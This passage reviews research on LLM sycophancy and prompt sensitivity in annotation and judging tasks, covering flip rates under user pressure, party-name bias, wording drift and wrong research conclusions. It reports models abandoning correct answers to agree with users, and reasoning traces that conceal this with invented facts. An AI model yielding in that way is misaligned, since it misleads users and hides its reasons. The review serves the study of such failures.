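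Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that deference to sources and deference to users are partly separate. They identified one pattern of internal activity linked to claims from sources and another linked to claims from users, and removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and agreement with wrong users by 42. It may therefore be possible to reduce deference to users while keeping most of the response to sources, though a model that has learned to resist users could still believe a bad source.

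### Training a model to hold its answer

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. Ma and colleagues tested a version of this on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before training, the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their correct answers, on average, when a user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" The researchers trained each model to keep its correct answers under this pressure, then measured whether it still corrected wrong answers when given evidence.

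The training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12 it also reduced useful corrections, sometimes slightly and sometimes severely. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of yielding fell by 33 points, but its rate of useful corrections fell by 49 to 54 points. The trade-off is not inevitable, since on questions about obscure people and things the same model's rate of yielding fell by 42 points while its rate of useful corrections rose by about 10.

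Training on both kinds of example together worked better. By the researchers' count, both behaviours improved in nine of the 16 combinations. Three of the seven failures were with Qwen3 8B. This model resisted pressure well to begin with, but yielded more often on all four datasets after training on pressure alone. A company that wants its annotation model to ignore stray opinions should therefore also train it on prompts with real information, such as a new rule or a corrected label.

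### What a flip rate hides

Much of this evidence comes from factual questions. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) used a task closer to annotation. They had 11 recent commercial models judge whether the behaviour in 240 short stories was "wrong" or "acceptable". After each judgement, the user either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the judgement without stating an opinion. To exclude random variation, the researchers measured how often models changed their judgement in identical conversations without the user's remark, and subtracted this from the rate of change with the remark.

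How often a model flipped after an opinion did not predict how often it flipped after a challenge. Across ten of the models, the rankings on these two measures had an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini flipped 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opinion but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points.

There is also some evidence of an internal difference. In small open models, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" work through different attention heads, the components that move information between tokens (*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*).

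Flips were also concentrated among borderline stories. Huang and Zhang first had each model judge every story 21 times. The effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 points larger on stories where at least four of the 21 answers differed from the rest than on stories where all 21 agreed. By Bayes' rule, some of the borderline flips could be reasonable. The many flips on clear stories are harder to defend. Claude Sonnet 5 flipped 17.5 points more often even on stories it had judged the same way all 21 times. Claude Opus 5 rarely changed its judgement on such stories, which is consistent with its resistance to changing answers in the factual tests.

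A separate set of arithmetic problems had known answers, so the researchers could check whether a flip was an improvement. When the user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and mostly ended up with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 usually gave in without showing new work, and it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones when the user disagreed. A flip rate alone does not show whether a model recalculated or simply gave in.

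When models had to answer yes or no, pressure from the user often made them more likely to say "no", whether they were asked if an action was wrong or if it was acceptable. A moderator who only asks "Is this comment toxic?" could mistake this bias for a change in the model's opinion of the comments. Reversing the wording of half the questions would help to reveal the bias.

### Does reasoning help?

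Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested six older models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. On questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered correctly without a suggestion, it adopted a user's wrong suggestion 38% of the time when answering directly and 8% when reasoning first. When the suggestion came from "a Stanford professor", reasoning cut the rate from 84% to 21%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was already resistant to users, went from 5% to 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate for users' suggestions, however, rose from 8% to 17%.

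When reasoning made a model more sycophantic, the written explanation often hid the cause. Some explanations contained calculation errors or invented facts that led to the suggested answer. On subjective questions, where sycophancy was more common, models tended to leave out the arguments against the user's view. Otherwise, the explanations differed little from normal ones in length, vocabulary, sentence structure or tone.

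Asking an annotation model for a reason before each label may therefore make it less sycophantic, but a plausible reason is weak evidence that the user's opinion had no effect. Comparing the label with the one the model gives when the opinion is removed from the prompt is a better check.

### Why labels are different from facts

A model should defer to the user more on an annotation task than on a factual question, because the user often has real authority over what the labels mean. If a moderator decides that sarcastic insults count as toxic, then they are toxic for that task, whereas a user's mistaken belief about chemistry does not change the right answer.

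Demonstrations have this authority without stating an opinion about the text to be labelled. A moderator who shows two sarcastic insults labelled "toxic" has given no opinion on the genius comment. If the model labels that comment "toxic" too, it has generalised from the examples, as the moderator wanted. A model that follows relabelled examples that contradict the codebook has failed to follow the definitions, but this isn't sycophancy in the strict sense. The two failures might still be related on Shapira and colleagues' account, since both involve giving too much weight to something in the prompt.

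One of their control tests suggests that the connection is limited. They replaced the category names in two classification tasks with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn the labels from 8 or 12 examples. Pruning the weights that supported sycophancy made little difference. Llama's accuracy went from 90% to 88% on film reviews and from 42% to 43% on news topics. Learning labels from examples apparently did not depend much on those weights. But the test had only 100 texts per task, none of its examples conflicted with a definition, and 42% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four topics.

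Users can also influence a model's verdict without stating their own. *SyPS* (2026) includes an example from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A model judged that a poster who wanted payment for "emotional labor" was in the wrong, but reversed its verdict when the same post was framed as a request for validation. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares a model's independent judgement of a post, taken as the majority of five answers, with its reply when the user sends the same text as a message. As the title indicates, emotional context made the models more sycophantic. Texts for annotation often come from people who want sympathy, so presenting them clearly as material to label is safer than presenting them as messages from the user.

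### Party names and source labels

Information about who wrote a text can shift the label a model gives it, even when nobody has stated an opinion. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, had four models label 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, neutral or negative. Each statement appeared once with each of four party names inserted, as in "We [Greens] stand for a modern and objective immigration policy," and once without one.

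The researchers' statistical model implies that about 42% of the statements would be labelled positive without a party name, 56% with the Greens' name and 26% with the far-right Freedom Party's. The statements were otherwise identical. The LLMs gave fairly consistent labels when the researchers repeated the same prompt, so random variation cannot explain a difference of this size.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names affect language models more than people. For a typical statement, they estimate that the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 46 percentage points for the models and 22 for human coders. Part of that gap may exist only because the models are more consistent. If a coder always labels a borderline statement the same way, a small influence can change all of those labels, while a less consistent coder's labels change more gradually. Unlike people,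 though, the models also reacted to the names of the two centrist parties. All four models are now old, and newer ones might behave differently.

A label shift caused by the party name is not sycophancy, because the party name is not the user's opinion. The name may even be good evidence, since "objective immigration policy" probably means something different in a far-right manifesto. But if the researcher wants to know whether the parties write differently about immigration, labels that depend on the party name make the comparison circular, so it is better to remove the names.

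In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether source labels affect model judges. Five small open models chose the better of two summaries, usually two paraphrases by the same language model. The prompt either had no source labels, described one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program, or swapped those labels.

They measured how much of the change in verdicts went towards the summary that the labels favoured. For judges that simply gave a verdict, the result was 100% with the original labels and about 0% with the swapped ones. These judges almost never declared a tie, so any verdicts that one summary lost went to the other, and the measure had to be close to 0% or 100% however small the change was. If the judges had consistently preferred one type of source, swapping the labels should have moved the verdicts in the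 opposite direction, but it did not. The results have no confidence intervals, so they are weak evidence of a preference for either source.

The effect was much larger in a different test, where the judges first saw swapped labels and then learned the original ones. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Judges that had to write down evidence for each criterion and then score the summaries only from those notes changed 5% to 22%. However, these judges called most pairs a tie when they saw no labels, which may have left fewer preferences to reverse. The study also had no condition in which the judges reconsidered without new labels, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again.

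### Telling the model the hypothesis

Researchers sometimes explain the purpose of a study in the annotation prompt, for example by writing, "We expect posts by opposition politicians to be more hostile." No published experiment seems to test directly whether stating such a hypothesis changes a model's labels. The experiments on opinions and party names suggest that it could, especially for borderline texts, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

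Telling the model a hypothesis about a group could do more damage than a remark about a single comment, because the hypothesis applies to every text from that group and could push many labels in the same direction. The labels would then seem to confirm what the researchers had told the model to expect.

A model without sycophancy would still have this problem. If opposition politicians really are more hostile, a model that follows Bayes' rule should label their posts hostile on slightly weaker evidence. The researchers would then be testing their hypothesis with labels that partly assume it. The simplest precaution is to leave the hypothesis out of the prompt.

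## Experiments that reword the instruction without changing the task

Two moderators who want the same labels will rarely write the same prompt. One might ask "Is this comment toxic?" and the other might write "Decide whether the comment below counts as toxic." Neither version adds an example, an opinion or a rule, so any difference in the labels should be arbitrary drift, provided both prompts ask for the same thing. But many supposedly equivalent prompts differ slightly in meaning.

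### Twenty prompts for one task

Liu wrote 20 prompts, ten formal and ten conversational, for sorting 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for: a number, location, person, description, entity or abbreviation. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%. Style explained little of this variation, with GPT-4o mini averaging 74% on the formal prompts and 70% on the conversational ones.

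GPT-4o mini's best prompt began "Examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer", and its worst began "If someone asks the following question, what kind of answer are they expecting". Both then listed the six categories. Most people would probably treat these as the same request, although the first also tells the model to think about the meaning. Neither prompt defined the categories. "Entity" could cover almost anything, so its boundary with "description" was unclear, and a small change in wording might have been enough to shift where the model drew it. A codebook defining each category might have reduced the variation between prompts.

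Liu also had models grade 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". GPT-4o mini's score ranged from 0.755 to 0.770 across 20 prompts, and Liu suggests that factual knowledge keeps the models' answers stable. However, the score gives partial credit, so a label one step away from the right one still earns 0.8. When Liu counted only identical labels, pairs of prompts agreed on 46% to 71% of statements. GPT-4o mini's average agreement on the question task was 71%, so the fact-checking labels were not clearly more stable.

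Some rewordings also changed the label definitions. The standard prompt reserved "pants on fire" for an inaccurate statement that "makes a ridiculous claim", while one rewording required the statement to be "completely false and highly misleading". A plausible lie fits the second definition better than the first, so a model that changed its label may have been following the new definition.

Taking a majority vote over several prompts made the question labels much more reproducible. For GPT-4o mini, average agreement rose from 0.71 with single prompts to about 0.95 with votes over ten, and accuracy improved by about 9%. Some of this agreement probably came from overlap between the sets of prompts, since two random sets of ten from a pool of 20 share five on average. Voting still seems to have worked better here than it did for shuffled batches, where more than half the flips remained after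 nine votes. This may be because a clear majority of prompts produced the same label for most questions.

Both models date from 2024, and one person wrote all the prompts. Newer models may be more stable, but prompts written by different researchers would probably vary more than these did.

### When a paraphrase raises the bar

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did more to check that their prompts were equivalent. They took existing instructions for grading chatbot replies, answers and summaries, had a language model write four paraphrases of each, and asked people to review the paraphrases. Five models then graded the same items using each original instruction and its four paraphrases.

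When the researchers repeated an identical prompt, the models' grades had a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two sets of labels) of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged about 0.40. It ranged from 0.26 for judging the overall quality of a chatbot's reply to 0.69 for judging whether a source text supported an answer.

One original prompt was "Is the response understandable?" A paraphrase used the phrase "clear and easy to comprehend" instead, which is stricter because a clumsy reply could be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Annotators compared pairs of prompts and rated how far both required the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, so they did not consider the prompts fully interchangeable.

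Subasic and colleagues gave the same rewordings to ten freelance annotators to see how much these differences affect people. The annotators' Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.63. These two measures usually give similar results, so it is unclear how well the annotators agreed. Even the lower figure is well above the models' average, which suggests that differences in meaning explain only part of the models' disagreement.

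A team that compared these prompts only by how well their grades matched human ratings would have missed the problem. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the correlation for the original prompt was within 0.02 of the best wording's. Averaging the grades from all five wordings raised the correlation to 0.54 or 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. A simple majority vote brought no consistent improvement. Voting can therefore make labels more reproducible without making them more accurate, especially if all the wordings lead the model to the same mistake. The gain from averaging may have come from grading each item five times rather than from varying the wording.

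### One comparison, asked many ways

Camuffo and colleagues gave a model one pair of business descriptions and asked it, from an investor's viewpoint, which business was more likely to succeed. They reworded the question several ways and ran each version 20 times, recording the probability the model gave to each answer. When they restructured the clauses, the probability differed from those in the other versions by 8 to 28 percentage points. Turning verbs into nouns moved the probability by 16.5 points from the original, but replacing words with synonyms moved it by about 3, which could have been chance.

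In a separate test, changing the question to ask which business description was better written shifted the answer by about 13 points, less than some of the changes in grammar did.

These are shifts in probability, not shares of changed labels. Even across 100 identical requests, GPT-4o's probability of choosing the first business ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Running each version 20 times averages out much of this noise, but it can't show whether the same rewording would have a similar effect on other texts. The finding that synonyms are safer than restructured sentences rests on one pair of descriptions.

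Changing the role assigned to the model had a much larger effect. Answers from an environmental activist's viewpoint differed from those from a founder's by 85 points. An activist might judge a business differently, so this arguably changes the task. But answers from an investor's and a founder's viewpoints also differed, by 16 points, although the task in both prompts was to choose the business more likely to succeed.

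### Four pictures of the same tweets

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested for social-desirability bias, a preference for answers that seem socially acceptable, using framings that a researcher might add with good intentions. Three 7-billion-parameter models labelled tweets with four prompts. The neutral prompt only gave the task. The safety prompt described the model as "deeply committed to safety, fairness, and avoiding harm" and said that it was being evaluated. The third prompt described the model as a deterministic function, and the fourth asked it to reason briefly before answering.

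The table shows the share of tweets that each model labelled as hate speech and, in a separate set of tweets, the share it labelled as opposing abortion.

| Label and model | True share | Neutral | Safety | Function | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Zephyr | 43.0% | 43.0% | 40.4% | 36.6% | 47.0% |
| Hate speech, Mistral | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 65.0% |
| Hate speech, Qwen2.5 | 43.0% | 70.6% | 68.6% | 67.8% | 68.0% |
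| Opposes abortion, Zephyr | 67.5% | 27.9% | 25.0% | 28.2% | 29.6% |
| Opposes abortion, Mistral | 67.5% | 43.9% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 53.9% |
| Opposes abortion, Qwen2.5 | 67.5% | 43.9% | 46.1% | 47.1% | 40.7% |

All three models flagged slightly less hate speech with the safety prompt than with the neutral prompt, although the safety prompt might be expected to have the opposite effect. Compared with the safety prompt, the step-by-step prompt raised Zephyr's estimate of hate speech by 6.6 points and lowered Mistral's by 5. The largest difference was in Mistral's estimate of the share of tweets opposing abortion, which was 37% with the safety prompt and 54% with the step-by-step prompt. The choice between these prompts would therefore determine whether a researcher reported that a majority of the tweets opposed abortion.

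The choice of model mattered even more. With the same neutral prompt, Mistral labelled 75% of the tweets as hate speech and Zephyr 43%.

Zephyr's 43% matched the true share of hateful tweets exactly, but only because its errors cancelled out. Of the 500 tweets, it missed about 68 hateful ones and wrongly flagged about 68 harmless ones. The step-by-step prompt overestimated the share by four points, but Kotte's figures imply that it reduced total errors from about 136 to 107. Picking the prompt with the more accurate share would therefore have produced more mislabelled tweets.

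### Answer formats, length and reasons

In *What's in a Prompt?*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) varied four features of annotation prompts: whether they included definitions, whether they asked for a label or a number, whether they asked for an explanation, and how long they were. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Falcon 7B on toxicity, sentiment, attitudes to rumours and the framing of news. Asking for a number instead of a label made all four models less accurate and less likely to answer in the required format. Shorter prompts saved money but reduced accuracy on some tasks, including toxicity. Asking for an explanation could greatly change how often the models used each label.

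Some of these changes do more than reword the instruction. A definition adds information about the task, and a request for an explanation has the model write more than the label. But a moderator might make either change without expecting it to affect the share of comments labelled toxic.

The answer format can reverse a model's judgement. Camuffo and colleagues gave models the statement that one business was better than another. GPT-4o mini almost always answered "no" when the choices were yes and no, but leaned towards "yes" on a five-point scale or when giving a probability. They also had models score a business plan on ten criteria. Asking about all ten in one prompt, instead of separately, shifted GPT-5's scores for some criteria by almost 10 points out of 100.

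Formatting can also affect accuracy. Liu cites an extreme case from earlier research in which changing capitals, spacing and separators moved a model's accuracy from 3.6% to 80.4%. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, another old model.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 64 prompt versions on political texts and found much smaller average effects. Explicit classification rules raised agreement with the human coders by about 3 percentage points, and the wording of the labels and giving the model a role each added between 1 and 2. These figures average over many texts and models, so they are consistent with the larger flip rates in the same study on texts the coders disagreed on.

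### How much of the instability is in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks using 12 prompt templates. One common scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the permitted answers, such as "A" and "B", without using the model's written answer. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read Gemma's written answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

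The same problem can affect annotation. If a moderator's software looks for the exact words "not toxic", it may miss a reply of "non-toxic" and record a label the model never gave. Earlier experiments with hateful posts had a related weakness because they counted any badly formatted answer as "harmless".

Better scoring does not remove all the variation. When human checkers scored a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, with all 12 templates. The other 27% includes every question where even one template changed the result, so any two templates would disagree much less often than that.

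Ratings on a long scale can look very stable. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had GPT models read baseball fans' comments and predict how each fan had rated the game from 0 to 10. For 94% of the 9,961 surveys, the predictions from four combinations of prompt and model were all within one point of each other. With GPT-4.1, a basic prompt and a more detailed one gave ratings within one point of each other 99.8% of the time, even though the detailed prompt added a procedure for weighing complaints against praise.

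But the two GPT-4.1 prompts gave exactly the same rating only 79% of the time, and other pairs of combinations agreed as little as 47% of the time. Whether this matters depends on what the ratings are for. A one-point change has little effect on an average unless many ratings move in the same direction. However, if a moderator removes every comment rated 8 or more for toxicity, a comment whose rating changes from 7 to 8 will be removed.

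*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) tested three rewordings of a prompt for judging how exposed 1,000 work tasks were to automation. Each rewording kept all the rules and thresholds. With each one, 96% to 98% of tasks stayed within one step of their original exposure level, but 11% to 16% switched between "exposed" and "not exposed".

Hong and colleagues also cite an experiment by Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2025) with 100 very different prompts, from a 32-word instruction to 563 words of Shakespearean prose. The wording had little effect on the correlations between measurements. This is good evidence that tone and length need not matter much, but correlations don't reveal every kind of drift, since they would stay the same if a new prompt raised every rating by one point.

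### People given the same altered instructions

People are also sensitive to how a question is worded, so a change in a model's labels isn't necessarily a fault. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open models the same altered instructions for rating offensiveness and identifying emotions. Each text had ten human labels per version of the instructions and 100 from each model. No one saw more than one version of the same task.

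The researchers measured how far each change moved the distribution of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. This gap does not by itself show that people were less stable, because ten answers give only a rough picture of a distribution, and two groups of ten would differ noticeably even with identical instructions. A trivial change, such as a different conjunction, produced a divergence of about 0.3 in people and no more than 0.1 in the models.

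The standard deviation between changes was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for the models, so the type of change mattered much less for people. Both people and models reacted to new sets of labels. Replacing the names of the emotions, for example, produced a divergence of 0.44 in people, clearly above their usual level. Reversing the order of the labels or adding typos generally affected people less than models.

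These smaller changes also shifted people's answers. In statistical tests, reversing the labels affected their ratings of offensiveness, and misspelling the labels affected their choice of emotion. However, each person labelled about 20 texts, and the tests treated every answer as independent. One unusually strict person could therefore influence about 20 answers, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

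A moderator who replaces "toxic" and "not toxic" with a five-level scale should expect different answers from people as well as models. A shift after a typing error is easier to call arbitrary drift. For several of the changes, the models' answers were closer to people's when both had the same version of the instructions. A team that checks a model against human labels should therefore give the human coders the same wording as the model.

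### Larger models and more reasoning

On three of four tasks in the experiment by Li, Papay and Klinger, Llama 3.3 70B reacted about half as strongly to minor changes as Llama 3.1 8B did. The larger model's advantage was usually smaller for changes that people might also react to, such as new labels or added definitions.

The evidence on more advanced models is mixed. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered multiple-choice exam questions without changing the right answer. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 0.4 points, but lowered GPT-5's by 5.7 at its minimum reasoning setting. Typing errors and spacing changes lowered every model's accuracy by 6 to 9 points. Altering an exam question is more like altering the comment in an annotation task than rewording the instruction. The experiment also measured accuracy, which can stay the same when individual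 answers change if the gains and losses cancel out.

Subasic and colleagues conclude that frontier models are still sensitive to rewording, but their test of GPT-5.1 doesn't show this, because it measured how often the model agreed with GPT-4o rather than with itself across wordings. More useful evidence comes from their main experiment, where Kimi K2.5, a newer open model, had an average kappa of 0.47 across wordings, only slightly better than GPT-4o's 0.42.

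More reasoning does not reliably help either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to rewording and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. Changing the amount of reasoning can also shift the answers to an identical prompt. When Camuffo and colleagues had GPT-5 compare two business plans, its average score rose from 55 with low reasoning to 65 with high reasoning, and the scores became more spread out. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, reasoning effort made almost no difference to the models' verdicts, perhaps because the models had an official solution to compare each answer with.

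## Replications of published studies: what unstable labels do to conclusions

Researchers usually use labels to compare groups of texts and report whether a difference is statistically significant. When labels change, the effect on that result depends more on which ones change than on how many.

### From labels to a result

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 posts by government politicians and 1,000 by opposition politicians, and wants to know which side is more hostile. 200 of the government posts and 300 of the opposition posts are actually hostile. With prompt A, a model mislabels 15% of the hostile posts and 15% of the non-hostile posts in each group. Its only mistake with prompt B is to miss a quarter of the hostile opposition posts, and with prompt C, a quarter of the hostile government posts.

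| Labels | Accuracy | Hostile, government | Hostile, opposition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 10.0 points |
| Prompt A | 85.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 7.0 points |
| Prompt B | 96.3% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 2.5 points |
| Prompt C | 97.5% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 15.0 points |

Prompts B and C produce different labels for only 6% of the posts, but the difference between the parties is six times as large with C as with B. The 2.5-point difference with B is not statistically significant, so a researcher who used B would miss an effect that the much less accurate prompt A reveals.

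Let $p$ be the true share of hostile posts in a group, $s$ the share of hostile posts that the model labels correctly and $c$ the share of other posts that it labels correctly. The model then labels a share $sp + (1-c)(1-p)$ of the group hostile. If $s$ and $c$ are the same in both groups, the measured difference is

$$(s + c - 1)(p_1 - p_2)$$

For prompt A, the first factor is 0.7, so a 10-point difference shrinks to 7. As long as the model does better than chance, errors of this kind shrink a difference but don't, on average, reverse it or create one. Errors that are more common in one group can do either.

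A prompt can produce larger errors for one side than the other without mentioning politicians. If a rewording makes the model slightly stricter on every post, the labels will change mostly on borderline posts, so measured hostility will change more for the side that writes more of them.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug study in which the true effect was 1.0. Labels that were 85% accurate, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. Two sets of labels that were about 94% accurate, with errors that depended on which drug the patient had received, gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

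They also reanalysed two published studies using labels from eight models. In a literacy trial by Kim and colleagues (2021), human graders' scores for pupils' essays had given an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the effect closest to the original.

The other study, by Rozenas and Stukal (2019), had found that Russian state television linked officials to good economic news more than to bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this result. One of the two, Gemma 3 27B, disagreed on half of the news items with gpt-oss-120b, whose labels supported the original finding. This suggests that the task left a lot of room for interpretation. Because these comparisons changed the model rather than the prompt, they show how changed labels can alter a finding but don't measure how much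 label drift alters findings.

### Thirteen million labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) varied the prompt as well as the model in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science research and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

With these labels they tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts. About half of the groupings came from the original data, such as the party that wrote a manifesto, and the rest from keywords, such as whether a tweet contained "Trump". For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model's labels, and treated the result from the human labels as correct. They use "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion, intentional or not, that results from a researcher's choice of model, prompt or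 settings.

Conclusions can be wrong in four ways. The table shows how often each error occurred with GPT-4o, the best model overall, and with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small one. For Type M errors, it instead shows the average error in the size of the difference.

| Error | Human labels | Model's labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I (false positive) | No significant difference | Significant difference | 26% | 26% |
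| Type II (missed effect) | Significant difference | No significant difference | 32% | 59% |
| Type S (wrong sign) | Significant difference | Significant, opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Type M (wrong size) | Significant difference | Significant, same direction, different size | Off by 41% | Off by 77% |

The overall risk, which is the sum of the first three rates divided by two, was 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for Llama 3.2 1B. It is the average of the error rates for hypotheses with no effect and hypotheses with one. It does not estimate how many published findings are wrong, because that also depends on how many of the hypotheses researchers test are true.

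The larger model missed and reversed fewer effects but produced just as many false positives. Random labels gave a false positive only 8% of the time. GPT-4o's labels were far more accurate than random ones but gave three times as many false positives, probably because its errors were often related to the groups.

The risk also varied by task. It was as low as 5% for detecting humour and exceeded 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology or the framing of an issue. High accuracy did not guarantee a low risk, since some labels on a short-essay task had a weighted F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

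Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the results are nearly identical, but the comparison counts the model's result as a false positive. When the p-value from the human labels was close to the usual threshold of 0.05, the false positive rate approached 70%. But Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results, and errors also occurred far from the threshold. The models they tested are now old, however, and were limited to 20-token answers, which left little room for reasoning.

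### Average risk and what a search can find

In the study, prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. But by choosing among the models and prompts, a researcher could get a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no true difference existed. Of the true differences, the researcher could hide 98.1% and reverse 68.3%.

GPT-4o reversed only 4% of true effects on average, although some combination of model and prompt could reverse most of them. Both can be true because a researcher who wants a particular answer can choose the combination that gives it. Suppose 100 combinations are available for one hypothesis, and four of them reverse the result. A researcher who picks one at random has a 4% risk of a reversal, but one who tries them all can always choose one that reverses the result.

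The figure of less than 1% also covers only two broad features of a prompt, whether it contained examples and how detailed it was, and doesn't measure the effect of one wording compared with another. The regression explained only 15% of the variation in errors, and the effects of individual wordings could be part of the remaining 85%. The regression also held label quality constant, so if a better prompt reduced errors by improving the labels, that benefit counted towards label quality.

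The 94.4% depends partly on weak models that few researchers would now choose. With only the seven best models, false positives were possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses without a true difference. These models produced a false positive about 27% of the time on average, and four independent attempts at that rate would yield at least one about 72% of the time. A dishonest researcher with 35 or more combinations to choose from therefore had roughly the same chance of finding a false positive as with four independent attempts. The combinations evidently shared many of their errors, but choosing among them still raised the chance of a false positive from about 27% to about 70%.

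Choosing the prompt before seeing any results and reporting every prompt tried would prevent this kind of selection. It would not reduce the average risk, which also affects honest researchers who use a single prompt.

### Do unstable labels mark ambiguous texts?

Every post in the example of the politicians had a correct label, but real texts may not have one. Nakamura and colleagues argue that much of what looks like model error is really ambiguity in the text or the codebook. They compared 13 models with three human coders on 100 texts from each of 14 studies. They also recruited 165 crowd-workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study.

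The models disagreed most on the texts that divided the coders. In the seven studies with the more reliable human coding, two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 8% of the time when all three coders agreed and 25% of the time when they did not. Crowd-workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the coders, although they agreed with the coders less often than most models did.

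Stronger evidence comes from five specialists with doctorates, who labelled texts from two of the studies. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% of the time on those where the models agreed least. With two possible labels, 60% is not much better than chance, so expertise did little to settle how those texts should be labelled.

Rewriting the codebook raised agreement among the coders and most of the recent models, which supports the same conclusion. The coders' improvement may be partly artificial, since they wrote the study and had already labelled the same texts under the old rules. But crowd-workers also disagreed less with one another under the new codebook. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, agreed less with the coders under the longer instructions.

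The tests with 64 prompt variants fit this account for six of the seven open models. The exception was Mistral 7B. In the more reliable studies, it labelled 19% of the texts the coders agreed on differently under two random variants, and 17% of those they disagreed on. A model's instability can therefore also come from a lack of ability, and Nakamura and colleagues recommend leaving out models that agree with people much less than people agree with one another.

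Even for a better model, ambiguity explains only part of the instability. The coders' agreement rates imply that they were unanimous on about 81% of the texts in the more reliable studies. GPT-OSS-20B's labels were much more stable on these texts, but the texts were so numerous that they account for about half of its disagreements between prompts. Some of these texts may still be ambiguous, since a fourth coder might have disagreed. But a researcher who assumed that every unstable label marked an ambiguous text would often be wrong.

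A model can label a text consistently even when human coders disagree about it. Nakamura and colleagues also ran the same prompt ten times at temperature 1. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the coders and on 11% of the others. Qwen2.5 7B changed its label on about 2% of the texts in each group, so its repeated runs didn't show which texts people found difficult.

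Label shifts can bias a comparison even when the posts are ambiguous and each label is defensible on its own. Ambiguity can explain why a small change in the prompt flips a label, but the change may be arbitrary. If a new wording moves most borderline posts towards "hostile", and the opposition writes more of those posts, the comparison between the parties will be biased.

Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well human annotators agreed on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This need not contradict the account above. Where several annotators had labelled a text, Baumann and colleagues generally removed it if the annotators disagreed, which took out many of the ambiguous texts. They also compared whole tasks, while Nakamura and colleagues compared texts within the same studies, and a text can be hard for both people and models without making the study's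 conclusion less reliable.

### Why more prompts cannot replace human labels

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that using many models or many prompts cannot recover the truth without some outside information about the errors. If a model labels 56% of texts toxic, the labels may be perfect, or they may be unrelated to toxicity, in which case the true share could be anything. Agreement between prompts doesn't show that the labels are correct, since the prompts may lead to the same mistakes.

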